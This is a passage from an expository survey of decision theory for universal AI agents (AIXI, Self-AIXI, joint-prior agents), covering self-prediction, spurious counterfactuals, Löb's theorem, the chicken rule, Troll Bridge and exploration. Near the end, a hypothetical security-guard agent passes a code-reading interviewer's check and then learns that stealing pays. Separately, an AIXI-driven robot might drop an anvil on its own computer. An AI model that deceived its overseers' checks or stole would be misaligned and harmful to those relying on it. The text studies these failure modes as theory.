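where r is an upper limit on the odds that an answer falls to the agent, and w(μ) is the prior weight of the program that describes the world. If each side answers half of the questions and w(μ) is 2^−100, the bound is about 69. For questions with a single correct answer, this is also a bound on the expected number of mistakes the agent will ever make.

Given what the agent can already see, the draw must not depend on the hidden answer, and the agent must not be able to predict which questions it will have to answer. Otherwise, it could learn one pattern for the answers it sees and never learn what to do when it has to answer. Ortega states explicitly that the result guarantees neither high reward nor safety. An agent that perfectly continues a harmful pattern satisfies the bound.

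### Where each rule fails by the standard of the other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two exact copies that maximise reward get 1 each if they treat their own actions as interventions, and 2 each if they condition on them. An evidential theorist concludes that the intervening agents ignored excellent evidence about each other. A causal theorist replies that each conditioning agent gave up a reward of 1, since defecting would have earned it more whatever its twin did.

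In the door example, the causal theorist has the stronger case, because a coin toss can't reveal where the prize is. But an evidential theorist can blame the prior instead of the rule. The agent considers only universes in which whoever chooses the door knows where the prize is, but the agent itself doesn't know. If it gave equal weight to universes in which it is only guessing, it would expect the prize behind the left door with probability 0.75 after picking that door. The first time it opened the wrong door, it would rule out the universes in which it knows, and conditioning would then give the correct answer of one half.

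This defense in effect requires a grain of truth. If ρ dominates the true universe, including the agent's actual policy, a conditioning agent can't stay deluded forever about the actions it takes. But an agent whose model has learned only from other people's behavior starts without an accurate model of its own behavior, and it may act on its delusions before it acquires one. An intervening agent can learn how the world responds without an accurate self-model, but it must know which parts of its model are causes.

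Everitt and colleagues judge the two rules by their outcomes and conclude that neither is fully satisfactory, because conditioning fails in the kitten problem and intervening fails in Newcomb's problem. They add that causal graphs omit an important kind of connection between copies. Two runs of the same program give the same output, although neither run causes the other.

This suggests why the cases differ. Someone choosing one decision rule for both twins would make them cooperate, since each would then get 2 instead of 1. Someone choosing one rule for everybody who meets a kitten would let them pet it, because refusing wouldn't cure anyone. Neither conditioning nor intervening leads to both choices. Timeless and updateless decision theory are attempts to do better, but Everitt and colleagues noted in 2015 that nobody had explicitly formalised either. Ten years later, *Embedded Universal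 Predictive Intelligence* set aside a related proposal, functional decision theory, partly because it was hard to formalise for agents that act over many steps.

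## Whether a deliberating agent can have probabilities for its own acts

An agent with a joint prior has a probability for its next action before it chooses one. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that no agent should have such a probability while it is deciding. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Spohn used the idea in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977) to criticise Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory, which assigns probabilities to acts just as it does to other events.

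In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes two versions of the thesis that deliberation crowds out self-prediction. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all. Under either thesis, other people may still predict what the agent will do.

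The strong thesis also affects beliefs about the world. If an event E is more likely when the agent does A than when it doesn't, then

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E|not A)] / [P(E|A) − P(E|not A)]

so an agent with the three probabilities on the right has a probability for A too. In the twin game, let A be the agent's cooperation and E the twin's. The three probabilities are then 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, which makes P(A) equal to (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.5. A conditioning agent could do without P(E), but an intervening agent plans with it.

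Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepts this consequence. He keeps only decision theories that need no probabilities other than those of outcomes given each act, and he denies that Newcomb's problem, as usually described, is a proper decision problem. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues that causal decision theory's need for probabilities of the agent's own acts counts against the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction.

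### Bets on one's own act

Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 to measure beliefs by bets. Suppose a bet costs C and pays S if won. If the agent would as willingly sell the bet at that price as buy it, C/S is its betting rate, and on this account also its probability. Spohn's argument, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, has three premises:

1. If an agent had a probability for an act, it would have a betting rate for it.
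2. An agent that controls the act will take a bet on it whenever the net gain, S − C, is large enough to make the act its best option, and otherwise not.
3. The net gain can change while C/S stays the same.

Suppose the agent needs a gain of more than 4 to prefer A. It will pay 10 for a bet on A that returns 15, because it gains 5, but it won't pay 4 for one that returns 6, because it gains only 2. The ratio of price to return, C/S, is two thirds in both cases. So the agent has no betting rate for A and, by the first premise, no probability for it.

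Rabinowicz objects that the second premise requires the agent to be certain that it will do A once it has bet on doing A. An agent that might take the bet and then fail to do A could sensibly refuse the bet. But an agent that is certain of its own rationality, and can work out what is rational, would also be certain that it won't take the worse options, and the weak thesis rules out such certainty.

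Rabinowicz then repairs the argument. The offer of a bet on A gives the agent a new motive to do A, even if the agent thinks it only likely that it would follow through, and so changes the probability that the bet was meant to measure. This reasoning seems to rule out betting rates for future choices too, because a bet on next week's choice also creates a motive. That motive disappears if we imagine that the agent forgets the bet at once, but this doesn't work when the agent bets and chooses at the same moment. Rabinowicz therefore grants that agents have no betting rates for their present options, but he rejects the argument's first premise, that every probability is a betting rate.

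Hájek's example shows why this is reasonable. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if someone offered him a million dollars for doing so. He already has a probability without the bet, and the bet would be a bad way to measure it because the offer would change that probability.

The argument has little force against Self-AIXI's self-model ζ, because a designer could read ζ's forecast for an action from the agent's program. The agent's response to a bet would not reveal that forecast. If someone paid the agent extra for pulling the left lever, the payment would become part of the lever's reward and could change what the agent did.

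### Whether such probabilities do any work

Spohn also argues that an agent compares its options by what each would lead to and how good that would be, and that the probability of choosing an option is not part of the comparison. Since neither the agent's choices nor its preferences would reveal such a probability, a model of its decisions should leave it out. Levi agrees and calls these probabilities "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, though he doesn't think they are incoherent.

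Rabinowicz replies that a belief about one's own choice need not be harmful even if it is useless. Someone who had good evidence yesterday about what she would choose today still has that evidence when she starts to deliberate, so it's unclear why she should discard the conclusion. The probability can also save effort, since she can give less thought to an option that looks unattractive and that she is unlikely to choose. Spohn answered that this concerns the process of deliberating, and he thinks decision theory is the wrong theory for that process. Hájek adds that a diner who is still choosing surely thinks she is more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol.

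In some problems, though, the probability of an act affects which act is best. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce, 2009) discusses one that Andy Egan devised. You can shoot a king whose death would improve the world. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. Thirty percent of people in your position have a brain lesion that would make them miss. Seventy percent of people with the lesion shoot, compared with 10% of those without it.

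With a 0.3 probability of having the lesion, shooting has a causal expected utility of 4, so you should apparently shoot. But the probability of the lesion is 0.3 only if the probability that you will shoot is 0.28. When you notice that you favor shooting, you should raise the probability that you will shoot, and therefore the probability that you have the lesion. If you became certain that you would shoot, the probability of the lesion would be 0.75 and shooting would be worth −5, which would give you reason to refrain. If you became certain that you would refrain, the probability of the lesion would be 0.125 and shooting would be worth 7.5, which would give you reason to shoot.

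Joyce's solution is for a causal decision theorist to act only after taking this evidence into account. In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, the agent repeatedly raises the probabilities of acts that look better than its current mixture of inclinations and lowers the others. Here the process ends when the probability of the lesion is one half and both options are worth 0, and Joyce holds that you may then choose either. At that point, the probability of shooting is 0.4 if you hold fixed the statistics on how the lesion affects behavior, and 0.6 if you hold fixed what shooting reveals about the lesion. Joyce leans towards the first method but has no argument that rules out the second.

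This is a good counterexample to the claim that act probabilities never matter, but it works only for agents that intervene. An agent that conditions on shooting gives the lesion a probability of 0.75 from the start, so it values shooting at −5 and refrains, however likely it thinks it is to shoot.

### Whether an option one is sure to reject is still an option

Levi's own argument for the strong thesis starts from the weak one:

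1. An act is an option for an agent only if the agent isn't certain that it won't do it.
2. An agent that has probabilities for its options, and bets accordingly, must be certain that it will choose one of the best.
3. So only the best options are options at all.
4. But then the rule "choose the best option" never excludes anything.

Levi thinks that a theory of rational choice must sometimes rule something out, so he gives up probabilities for the agent's own acts. He supports the second premise with another bet. Suppose an agent prefers the left lever and can buy a bet that pays 1 if it pulls left. At any price up to 1, buying the bet and pulling left is at least as good as any other plan. The agent's betting rate for pulling left is therefore 1, and if betting rates are probabilities, the agent is certain that it will pull left.

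Rabinowicz replies that willingness to do two things together doesn't imply willingness to do one of them alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't want to accelerate if he might not change lanes. Similarly, an agent that might not pull left shouldn't pay full price for the bet. Levi answers that the agent controls both the bet and the pull, so it has no reason to doubt that it will pull left. He thinks an agent that does doubt this is predicting its act rather than deliberating about it.

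Hájek raises two objections that don't depend on betting. An agent can be certain that it will choose the best option without knowing which one that is, and it deliberates to find out. An ideal agent that saw the answer immediately would have nothing to deliberate about, so he says "rationality crowds out deliberation" in that case. He also rejects the first premise, because someone who is certain of choosing the red wine is still able to choose the white.

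The second of these objections seems right about ability. Levi can define "option" more narrowly, but then it is less troubling that only the best options remain, since the agent may have compared them with other acts before ruling those acts out.

### Deciding and predicting as two routes to the same belief

Huw Price and Yang Liu defend a middle position. In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), they compare deliberation to how people know their own minds, as Richard Moran describes it. Someone who wants to know whether she believes it is raining normally considers the weather, not herself. Similarly, someone who asks herself what she is about to do normally considers what is worth doing. While she deliberates, her belief about her act comes from her decision, so evidence about her habits plays no part in that belief. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) draws a similar contrast between predictions,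 which are based on evidence about what is likely, and decisions, which give you a view of your future based on reasons for acting.

A guest at a bed and breakfast is placing an order when she says whether she will have toast today, but making a forecast when she says whether she expects to have it tomorrow. If the owner asks whether she will have toast today and also whether she expects to, the second question only repeats the first.

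Hájek objects that the thesis makes probabilities vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends, without any new evidence. Liu and Price reply that such gaps are ordinary. If Miss Marple was 75% sure that the butler did it and is now working through a new clue, it would be misleading to say she is still 75% sure.

Joyce rejects Levi's thesis but holds that deliberating agents may ignore evidence about what they are likely to do, because a belief about one's own decision can make itself true. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, conclude that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words, because Joyce counts an intention as a kind of belief and Levi doesn't.

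They add that it is easy to build a system that breaks the rule. For example, an agent could have a phone assistant that studies the agent's record and predicts what the agent will do, even while the agent deliberates. Whether the agent then has a probability for its act depends on whether the assistant counts as part of the agent. Self-AIXI has this structure, with ζ as the assistant and the comparison of Q-values as the part that decides.

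### Present choices and later ones

Levi and Joyce restrict their claims to the choice an agent is making now. According to Levi, an agent may predict its later choices just as it predicts other people's, including what it would choose later if it took a given option now. Spohn at first seemed willing to exclude probabilities for later acts too, but Rabinowicz reports that Spohn had changed his mind by 1999. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), Spohn goes further and describes "reflexive" decision models, which represent how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause its acts. He uses them to argue that even causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem.

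An agent would find it very difficult to plan without some view of its later choices. In a game Rabinowicz describes, the first player can stop, which gives both players 9, or continue. If the second player also continues, the first player then chooses whether both get 10 or both get 0. Even if the first player is sure that the second will continue, the first should continue only if the probability of later choosing 10 for each is above 0.9.

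The universal agents differ in which of these predictions they have and which they use:

| Agent | Probability for the present act | Probabilities for later acts |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | none | none; assumes the best choice |
| Self-AIXI | has one but doesn't choose by it | uses them to value the present act |
| Full planner with a joint prior | has one but ignores it | has them but assumes the best choice |
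| Ortega's imitator | samples its act from it | doesn't need them |

AIXI satisfies the strong thesis, so none of the three arguments applies to it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that its full planner has a self-model but doesn't use it when optimising. Spohn's charge therefore holds for this planner, whose self-model is useless for choosing actions. The charge doesn't apply to Ortega's imitator, because it doesn't compare expected rewards.

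Self-AIXI's formula for updating on a candidate action divides by ζ(a|h), the probability of that action. The division only rescales the policy weights so that they add up to 1. If every candidate policy became half as likely to take the action, the action's value wouldn't change. This is why jumping on the island stayed worth 0.09 however unlikely it became.

To choose, Self-AIXI therefore needs only forecasts of what it would do after each action, which Levi allows. It still violates the strong thesis, because its policy weights and the candidates' predictions together determine a probability for its present act. It would be odd to delete that probability, because the agent may have used the same forecast one step earlier, when the present choice was still in the future, and it will need the candidates' predictions again to learn from the action it takes.

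With a reflective oracle, the probability of the present act can matter more. In the lever game with the machine that consults the oracle, that probability had to be exactly 0.8 for the levers to be equally good. Joyce's agent reaches a similar balance by revising its beliefs step by step, while the oracle's answers are consistent from the start.

Levi's premise about options also has a counterpart in these agents. Self-AIXI and the joint planner value an action by conditioning on it, so if all their hypotheses give the action probability zero, Bayes' rule gives no prediction of what would follow. The action still remains an option, because these agents compare every action on a fixed list, including those they are certain not to take.

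## What goes wrong when an agent is certain of its own choice

An agent that is certain it won't take an action may misjudge what the action would lead to, and that misjudgment may be its only reason for not taking it. Researchers first studied this in agents that reason by proof. AIXI and its relatives use probabilities instead, but those that predict their own actions can make a similar mistake.

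### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and that of its world, which simply pays out whichever bill it takes. Let A be the bill it takes and U the money it gets. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of the form

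(if A = 5 then U = x) and (if A = 10 then U = y)

where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

This looks safe, but if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5. It does so because it can prove the following statement, P:

if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0

The second half of P is true if the agent takes the 5, although it looks false. In the logic the agent uses, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, whatever Y is. So if the agent takes the 5, "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true, and so is "if A = 10 then U = 1,000,000". Neither describes what the agent would get by taking the 10, but the agent uses such statements as if they did. Demski and Garrabrant call a conditional used this way a spurious counterfactual.

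So P is true if the agent takes the 5. To see why the agent does take it, we need a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. It concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, in which one can write statements about the system's own proofs. If such a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it also proves P. The argument runs as follows:

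1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent's search succeeds, and it takes the 5.
2. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true too.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. All of this follows from the two programs' source code, so the system can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

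Every step is valid, and more thinking time doesn't help.

Löb's theorem depends on a sentence S that refers to itself: "if S is provable, then P is true". If the system can prove S, it can also prove that S is provable, and from these two results it can prove P. The system also proves that P is true if P is provable, so it proves that P is true if S is provable, which is S itself. It can then prove that S is provable, and P follows.

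*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the theorem to three rules about provability combined with self-referential sentences of this kind. Many standard logics of knowledge and belief obey the same rules, and they become inconsistent once an agent can form such sentences. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for systems with limited resources for writing and checking proofs, so limited computing power does not by itself avoid the problem.

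Demski and Garrabrant admit that their agent's design biases the example, because the agent takes the 5 when it finds a proof and the 10 by default. An agent that tries short proofs first and acts on whatever it finds would take the 10, since it is easy to prove what each bill pays. But if we replace the world's program with an equivalent one that is harder to analyse, the shortest proof may be a spurious one that doesn't require that analysis.

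People can have equally strange beliefs about what they won't do. Someone who knows she will take the 10 might think she would have to be blind to take the 5. This does no harm, because the 5 still looks worse. The formal agent's strange belief is about the better option and keeps the agent from taking that option.

### Taking any action the agent proves it won't take

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) presents a repair that Slepnev credits partly to Vladimir Nesov. (UDT is updateless decision theory.) The agent first checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action, and if so, takes that action immediately. Otherwise it looks for a proof of how much utility each action yields and takes the action that yields the most. Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe", and others call it the "chicken rule".

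Suppose an agent with this rule could prove "if A = 10 then U = 0". It can also prove "if A = 10 then U = 10" directly from the world's source code. Together these prove that A is not 10, so the rule would make the agent take the 10, and the system would have proved something false. If the system proves only true statements, the spurious first proof doesn't exist, and the agent never has to act on the rule. It finds only the genuine proofs and takes the 10 because that gives more utility.

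To apply the rule, the agent needs an oracle that determines whether a statement is provable, because it might otherwise search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents with such an oracle. For each action, the agent uses the oracle to check a list of possible payoffs in order, and records the first one that the action provably yields. If the list for the 5 starts with 5 and the list for the 10 starts with 0, the agent takes the 5.

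Benson-Tilsen proves that only one kind of list guarantees the best choice whatever the actions' payoffs are. Every list has to start with the highest possible payoff. This amounts to the chicken rule. If the agent could prove that it won't take some action, it could also prove that the action yields the highest payoff, so it would take the action it had proved it wouldn't take.

Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfactory, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its program would keep the rule.

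The protection is also limited to an agent's judgments about itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) applies a related procedure to a program that always outputs "low", in a world where "medium" pays more and "high" pays most. The procedure looks for an output that provably leads to the highest payoff. Because the program provably never outputs "medium", one can also prove that outputting "medium" leads to the highest payoff, so the procedure may recommend "medium".

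### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski presents a problem by Sam Eisenstat in which the chicken rule harms the agent. The agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge or 0 for wading through a stream. If it crosses the bridge for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In one version, the agent reasons with probabilities and is certain of everything it can prove. Under the chicken rule, it crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, and wades if it assigns probability zero to wading. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and wades if the two are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

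Crossing because it looks better would be perfectly safe. Yet the agent wades, because it can prove the statement X, "if I cross, I get −10":

1. Suppose that X is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of X, so crossing can't have looked better than wading.
3. It must therefore have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
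4. Therefore, if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.

The agent is certain that the bridge would blow up, so it doesn't weigh a small risk of an explosion against a large gain from crossing. It would wade even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point.

In another version, for agents that rely only on proofs, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and its formal system is inconsistent. Demski accepts that wading is reasonable there, since such an agent can't prove that its own system is consistent. But it is still odd that the agent is certain crossing would cause an explosion. In the version with probabilities, wading is a mistake.

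Troll Bridge doesn't contradict Benson-Tilsen's theorem, which assumes that payoffs depend only on what the agent does. The troll also responds to why the agent does it, which few real environments do. Still, the example shows that the chicken rule can't prevent every spurious counterfactual, though dropping the rule would bring back the more common ones. Another idea was to recognise spurious conditionals by the lengths of their proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a counterexample to this idea that is similar to Troll Bridge but has no troll.

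In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues that agents should evaluate actions by conditioning on them, because agents that don't can be sold combinations of bets that are sure to lose. He still considers Troll Bridge a real problem for agents that condition on their actions.

### Actions with probability zero

The universal agents don't search for proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to them directly. For agents that use probabilities, Benson-Tilsen notes, the problem of spurious counterfactuals becomes that of conditioning on an event with probability zero. If an agent gives action a probability zero, it also gives probability zero to a followed by percept e, so

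P(e|a) = P(a and e) / P(a) = 0/0

Demski and Garrabrant point out that an ideal Bayesian agent has trouble avoiding certainty about its own choice. It gives every logical truth probability 1, so if it knows its own source code, it should also know what it will do. Self-AIXI starts out uncertain because it doesn't derive its next action from its program. But if it is deterministic and ζ learns to predict it, the probabilities of the actions it doesn't take go to zero. As ζ's predictions improve, Self-AIXI has to condition on less and less likely events to evaluate those actions.

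*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* rules out zero probabilities by assuming that the agent's prior contains a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that ρ gives positive probability to every finite history and to every action that could follow it. One way to satisfy this assumption is to include in the prior a universe where all actions and percepts are uniformly random.

The assumption guarantees that the agent has a prediction for every action, but the prediction can still be absurd. Suppose an agent with a joint prior faces the five-and-ten choice repeatedly and considers two universes:

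- In the first, with weight 0.99, the agent always takes the 5 and gets 5.
- In the second, with weight 0.01, everything is random. The agent takes either bill with equal probability, and gets 0, 1, 5 or 10 with equal probability whichever it takes.

Only the random universe allows the agent to take the 10. If the agent took the 10, it would become certain that it was in the random universe, where it should expect an average of 4. It expects almost 5 from taking the 5, so it takes the 5, and each round increases the weight of the first universe. That universe describes exactly what happens, since the agent always takes the 5 and gets 5. The prior therefore has both a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, but the agent still never finds out that the 10 pays 10.

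### When a rare action looks like a malfunction

In that example, no sensible hypothesis allowed for the better action. But an agent can go wrong even if one does, as long as it makes the action rare enough. Suppose action L is worth 5, and action R is worth 10 if the agent follows it up competently and 0 if it doesn't. Self-AIXI considers two policies that it might be running:

- "Competent" has weight 0.999. It plays R with probability one in a million, and then follows it up well.
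- "Careless" has weight 0.001. It plays R half of the time, and then follows it up badly.

To value R, the agent works out what it would believe about itself after playing R. The possibility that it is careless contributes 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 to the probability of R, and the possibility that it is competent contributes only about 0.000001. After R, the agent would be 99.8% sure that it was careless, which makes R worth about 0.02. It therefore plays L, although it is currently 99.9% sure that it is competent.

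Without the update, the agent would value R at 9.99, which is much closer to the truth because it would choose well at the next step, as in the L/R game. But in that game, dropping the update led to the worse choice, so it isn't a general remedy.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar case, in which an agent almost always takes an inferior action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. Conditional on taking the best action, it would even pay to have itself reset. They conclude that conditional probabilities can reflect whatever might cause the agent to take an action, even if that cause is irrelevant to what would follow if the agent chose it. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski compares this to chess. A player considering an unusual move should work out where it leads without assuming that only a bad player would make it. Otherwise she may avoid a good move just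 because she never makes it.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that these problems can remain even if an agent never fully trusts its hardware and so is never certain of its choice. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the spurious proof for those 95%. If the remaining doubt is about hardware faults, the agent will imagine every unusual action as the result of a fault.

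Experience can sometimes correct the mistake. If the agent plays the game repeatedly and considers only the current round's reward, each L halves the odds that it is careless. After nine rounds, R is worth 5.06, so the agent plays it. But if competent's probability of playing R also halves every round, R stays worth about 0.02 forever. This version of competent almost perfectly predicts an agent that always plays L, so ζ dominates the agent's own policy, and the self-model passes every test the agent gives it.

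### Predicting percepts and predicting actions

Self-AIXI makes this mistake only about its own later actions. Each of its environments specifies what would follow any action, and the weights on these environments don't depend on what the agent does. So it may be wrong about what R leads to because it has little experience of R, but not because it considered itself unlikely to play R. But ζ has to predict what follows R with policy weights that the agent has updated on R.

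Agents that reason by proof could avoid the problem in a similar way. Benson-Tilsen notes that, if payoffs depend only on the action, an agent could work out what payoff any program would get for taking that action, without referring to itself. He doesn't use this approach, because he is interested in agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction.

An agent with a joint prior can make the mistake about percepts too, because it updates the weights of whole universes on its actions. Suppose R now pays immediately and needs no follow-up. In a universe with weight 0.999, the agent plays R with probability one in a million and R pays 10. In a universe with weight 0.001, the agent plays R half the time and R pays 0. By the same arithmetic as before, the agent values R at about 0.02. Self-AIXI, with the same environments and weights, values R at 9.99.

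*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes joint agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in. Such an agent avoids R because playing it would suggest that the agent lives in the bad universe. The table shows which predictions an out-of-character action can distort.

| Agent | Predictions of percepts | Predictions of its own later actions |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | safe | makes none |
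| Self-AIXI | safe | exposed |
| Full planner with a joint prior | exposed | doesn't use them |
| One-step planner with a joint prior | exposed | exposed |

A joint agent can't simply ignore what its actions indicate about the world, because it needs that evidence to cooperate with its twin. If it treated its actions as interventions, it would value R at 9.99, but it would then need to know what follows R in every universe. A universe that assigns R probability zero doesn't determine what follows it.

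### Forcing the agent to explore

If an agent goes wrong because it never takes certain actions, an obvious remedy is to make it take them occasionally. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* discusses this remedy for agents that use logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market. A trader in that market can bet that an action would turn out badly. If the bet leads the agent to avoid the action, nothing tests the bet, so the trader loses no money and can bet the same way in the next round. An agent that explores will sometimes take the action anyway and get data on its consequences.

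Exploration also helps in the example with the careless policy. If the competent policy explored, playing R with probability 0.005, its weight after R would be 0.91 and R would be worth about 9.1. For R to be worth more than L from the start, the competent policy has to play R at least about once in 2,000 rounds. Kim and Lee's optimality theorem for an exploring version of Self-AIXI also relies on the agent trying every action.

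Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploratory rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. They suggest making the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

Exploring at random with probability ε is very similar to the chicken rule, which makes an agent take an action if it has proved that it won't. *Troll Bridge* connects the two in small steps. The agent could instead take an action if it gives that action probability zero, or if it gives it a probability below some small ε. Random exploration is only slightly different from this last version.

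The same objection applies to exploration. If the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore, an agent that reasons logically can again use Löb's theorem to prove that crossing is bad. According to Demski, an agent based on a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time and then stop when it finds the proof. A typical reinforcement learner, which doesn't reason about proofs, has a milder problem. It may never learn to cross if it only crosses while exploring, but if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough, it crosses from the beginning and keeps doing so.

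An exploratory action can also have different consequences from a chosen one in situations more ordinary than the troll example. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that applies for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. Suppose each shift pays 10, a theft brings in another 5, and the interviewer rejects any agent that would steal on more than 1% of its shifts. An agent that steals only when exploring, on 0.5% of its shifts, gets the job and learns that a shift with a theft pays 15. This suggests that it should steal on every shift, but an agent that did so would never have been hired. Kim and Lee's theorem doesn't rule out this mistake, because it compares the agent with the best policy in the same environment, and in this environment the interviewer has already hired the agent.

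The same thing happens when copies explore independently. Suppose two copies play the twin game repeatedly, normally defect, and each cooperate at random 1% of the time. When one cooperates, the other still defects 99% of the time, so cooperating earns 0.02 on average and defecting earns 1.02. Both copies learn to keep defecting, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. In the discussion of Slepnev's essay, one commenter pointed out about a similar proposal that randomising gives the intended answer only if the copies randomise together, which isn't realistic in games like the prisoner's dilemma.

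A causal decision theorist would say the copies have learned correctly. But an agent that conditions on its action needs to know how its twin acts when the agent itself cooperates deliberately, and it can't learn this from its random moves.

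## Whether a self-model makes a universal agent embedded

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate dualistic agents with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He interacts with the game only through the screen and controller, and he can hold in his mind the whole game and every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change his brain. An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of the world it models, so the world can change it.

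Researchers disagree about how far self-prediction makes an agent embedded. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, predicting actions and percepts jointly "lifts the barrier between external environment and self", but Self-AIXI still belongs to the older, decoupled setting. Wyeth and Hutter favor reflective AIXI, which plans as AIXI does and has no self-model. Wyeth thinks Self-AIXI makes little sense as a theory of embedded agency and points out that its designers wanted to explain how agents store the results of planning.

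They disagree partly because "embedded" covers several different properties. We can ask six questions about an agent:

- Does it predict its own actions?
- Can its own policy be evidence about the world?
- Is its own computation among the processes it considers possible?
- Can it represent being altered or destroyed?
- Does it account for the cost of its thinking?
- Does it do without a fixed channel of actions and percepts?

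The table gives the answers for five agents, with separate rows for alteration and destruction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls agents with a joint prior over universes "embedded Bayesian agents".

| Test | AIXI | Self-AIXI | Reflective AIXI | Joint AIXI | Embedded Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts its actions | no | yes | no | yes, perhaps badly | yes |
| Policy can be evidence about the world | no | no | no | yes | if its prior is coupled |
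| Own computation among its hypotheses | no | with an oracle | yes | no | with an oracle |
| Represents being altered | no | as changed later actions | no | no | as changed later actions, if it plans one step ahead |
| Represents being destroyed | as an end to rewards | as an end to rewards | as an end to rewards | as an end to rewards | as an end to rewards |
| Accounts for the cost of thinking | no | no | no | no | no |
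| Has no fixed channel | no | no | no | no | no |

### Agents among their own hypotheses

Unlike AIXI and joint AIXI, reflective AIXI can consider a world that contains it, because it has an oracle. Wyeth and Hutter also give a practical reason to prefer it. Some reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a randomised program can keep refining its estimate of what reflective AIXI would do, and one can stop the program at any time and use the current estimate. No one has shown that exact AIXI can be approximated in this way.

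Reflective AIXI considers its own computation only in the sense that an environment may contain another machine that runs the same policy. It cannot use its own choices as evidence about what that machine will do, whereas an agent with a joint prior can. This difference is the main support for the claim that joint prediction removes the barrier between the agent and its environment.

Wyeth shows that if the agent has a reflective oracle, Self-AIXI's prior and the joint prior dominate each other. Self-AIXI's mixtures ζ and ξ together form a universe that the oracle can compute, so the joint mixture includes that universe as a hypothesis. The joint mixture's forecasts of actions form a policy and its forecasts of percepts form an environment, and Self-AIXI's classes contain both. Wyeth concludes that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded, and that an agent with a joint prior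 can learn that it isn't. The choice of prior still matters when evidence is scarce, for example if an agent meets its copy only once.

### The anvil problem

An old objection to AIXI is that, if it controlled a robot, it might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen. None of AIXI's hypotheses describes a world in which crushing the computer stops AIXI from choosing well. Some describe a world in which the rewards end when the anvil lands, but until then AIXI's experience may fit these hypotheses no better than ones in which the rewards continue.

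Suppose the robot's work earns a reward of 0.5 per step. AIXI gives a weight of 0.6 to a world where dropping the anvil leads to a reward of 1 per step forever, and 0.4 to a world where it ends all rewards. Dropping the anvil then has an expected reward of 0.6 per step, so the robot drops it. AIXI might also have the opposite weights and leave the anvil alone.

*The Problem with AIXI*, an essay written partly as a dialogue, discusses whether training could prevent such accidents. One idea is to punish the robot whenever it goes near something dangerous. This works for cliffs if the robot's job is to cure cancer, but a robot that rescues mountain climbers has to work near cliffs. Trial and error is also unreliable when a single mistake is fatal. A character called Xia suggests that engineers make many small, safe changes to AIXI's hardware until it has a correct model of that hardware. For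 example, they might hold a magnet to a fuse and let AIXI see its right arm slow down.

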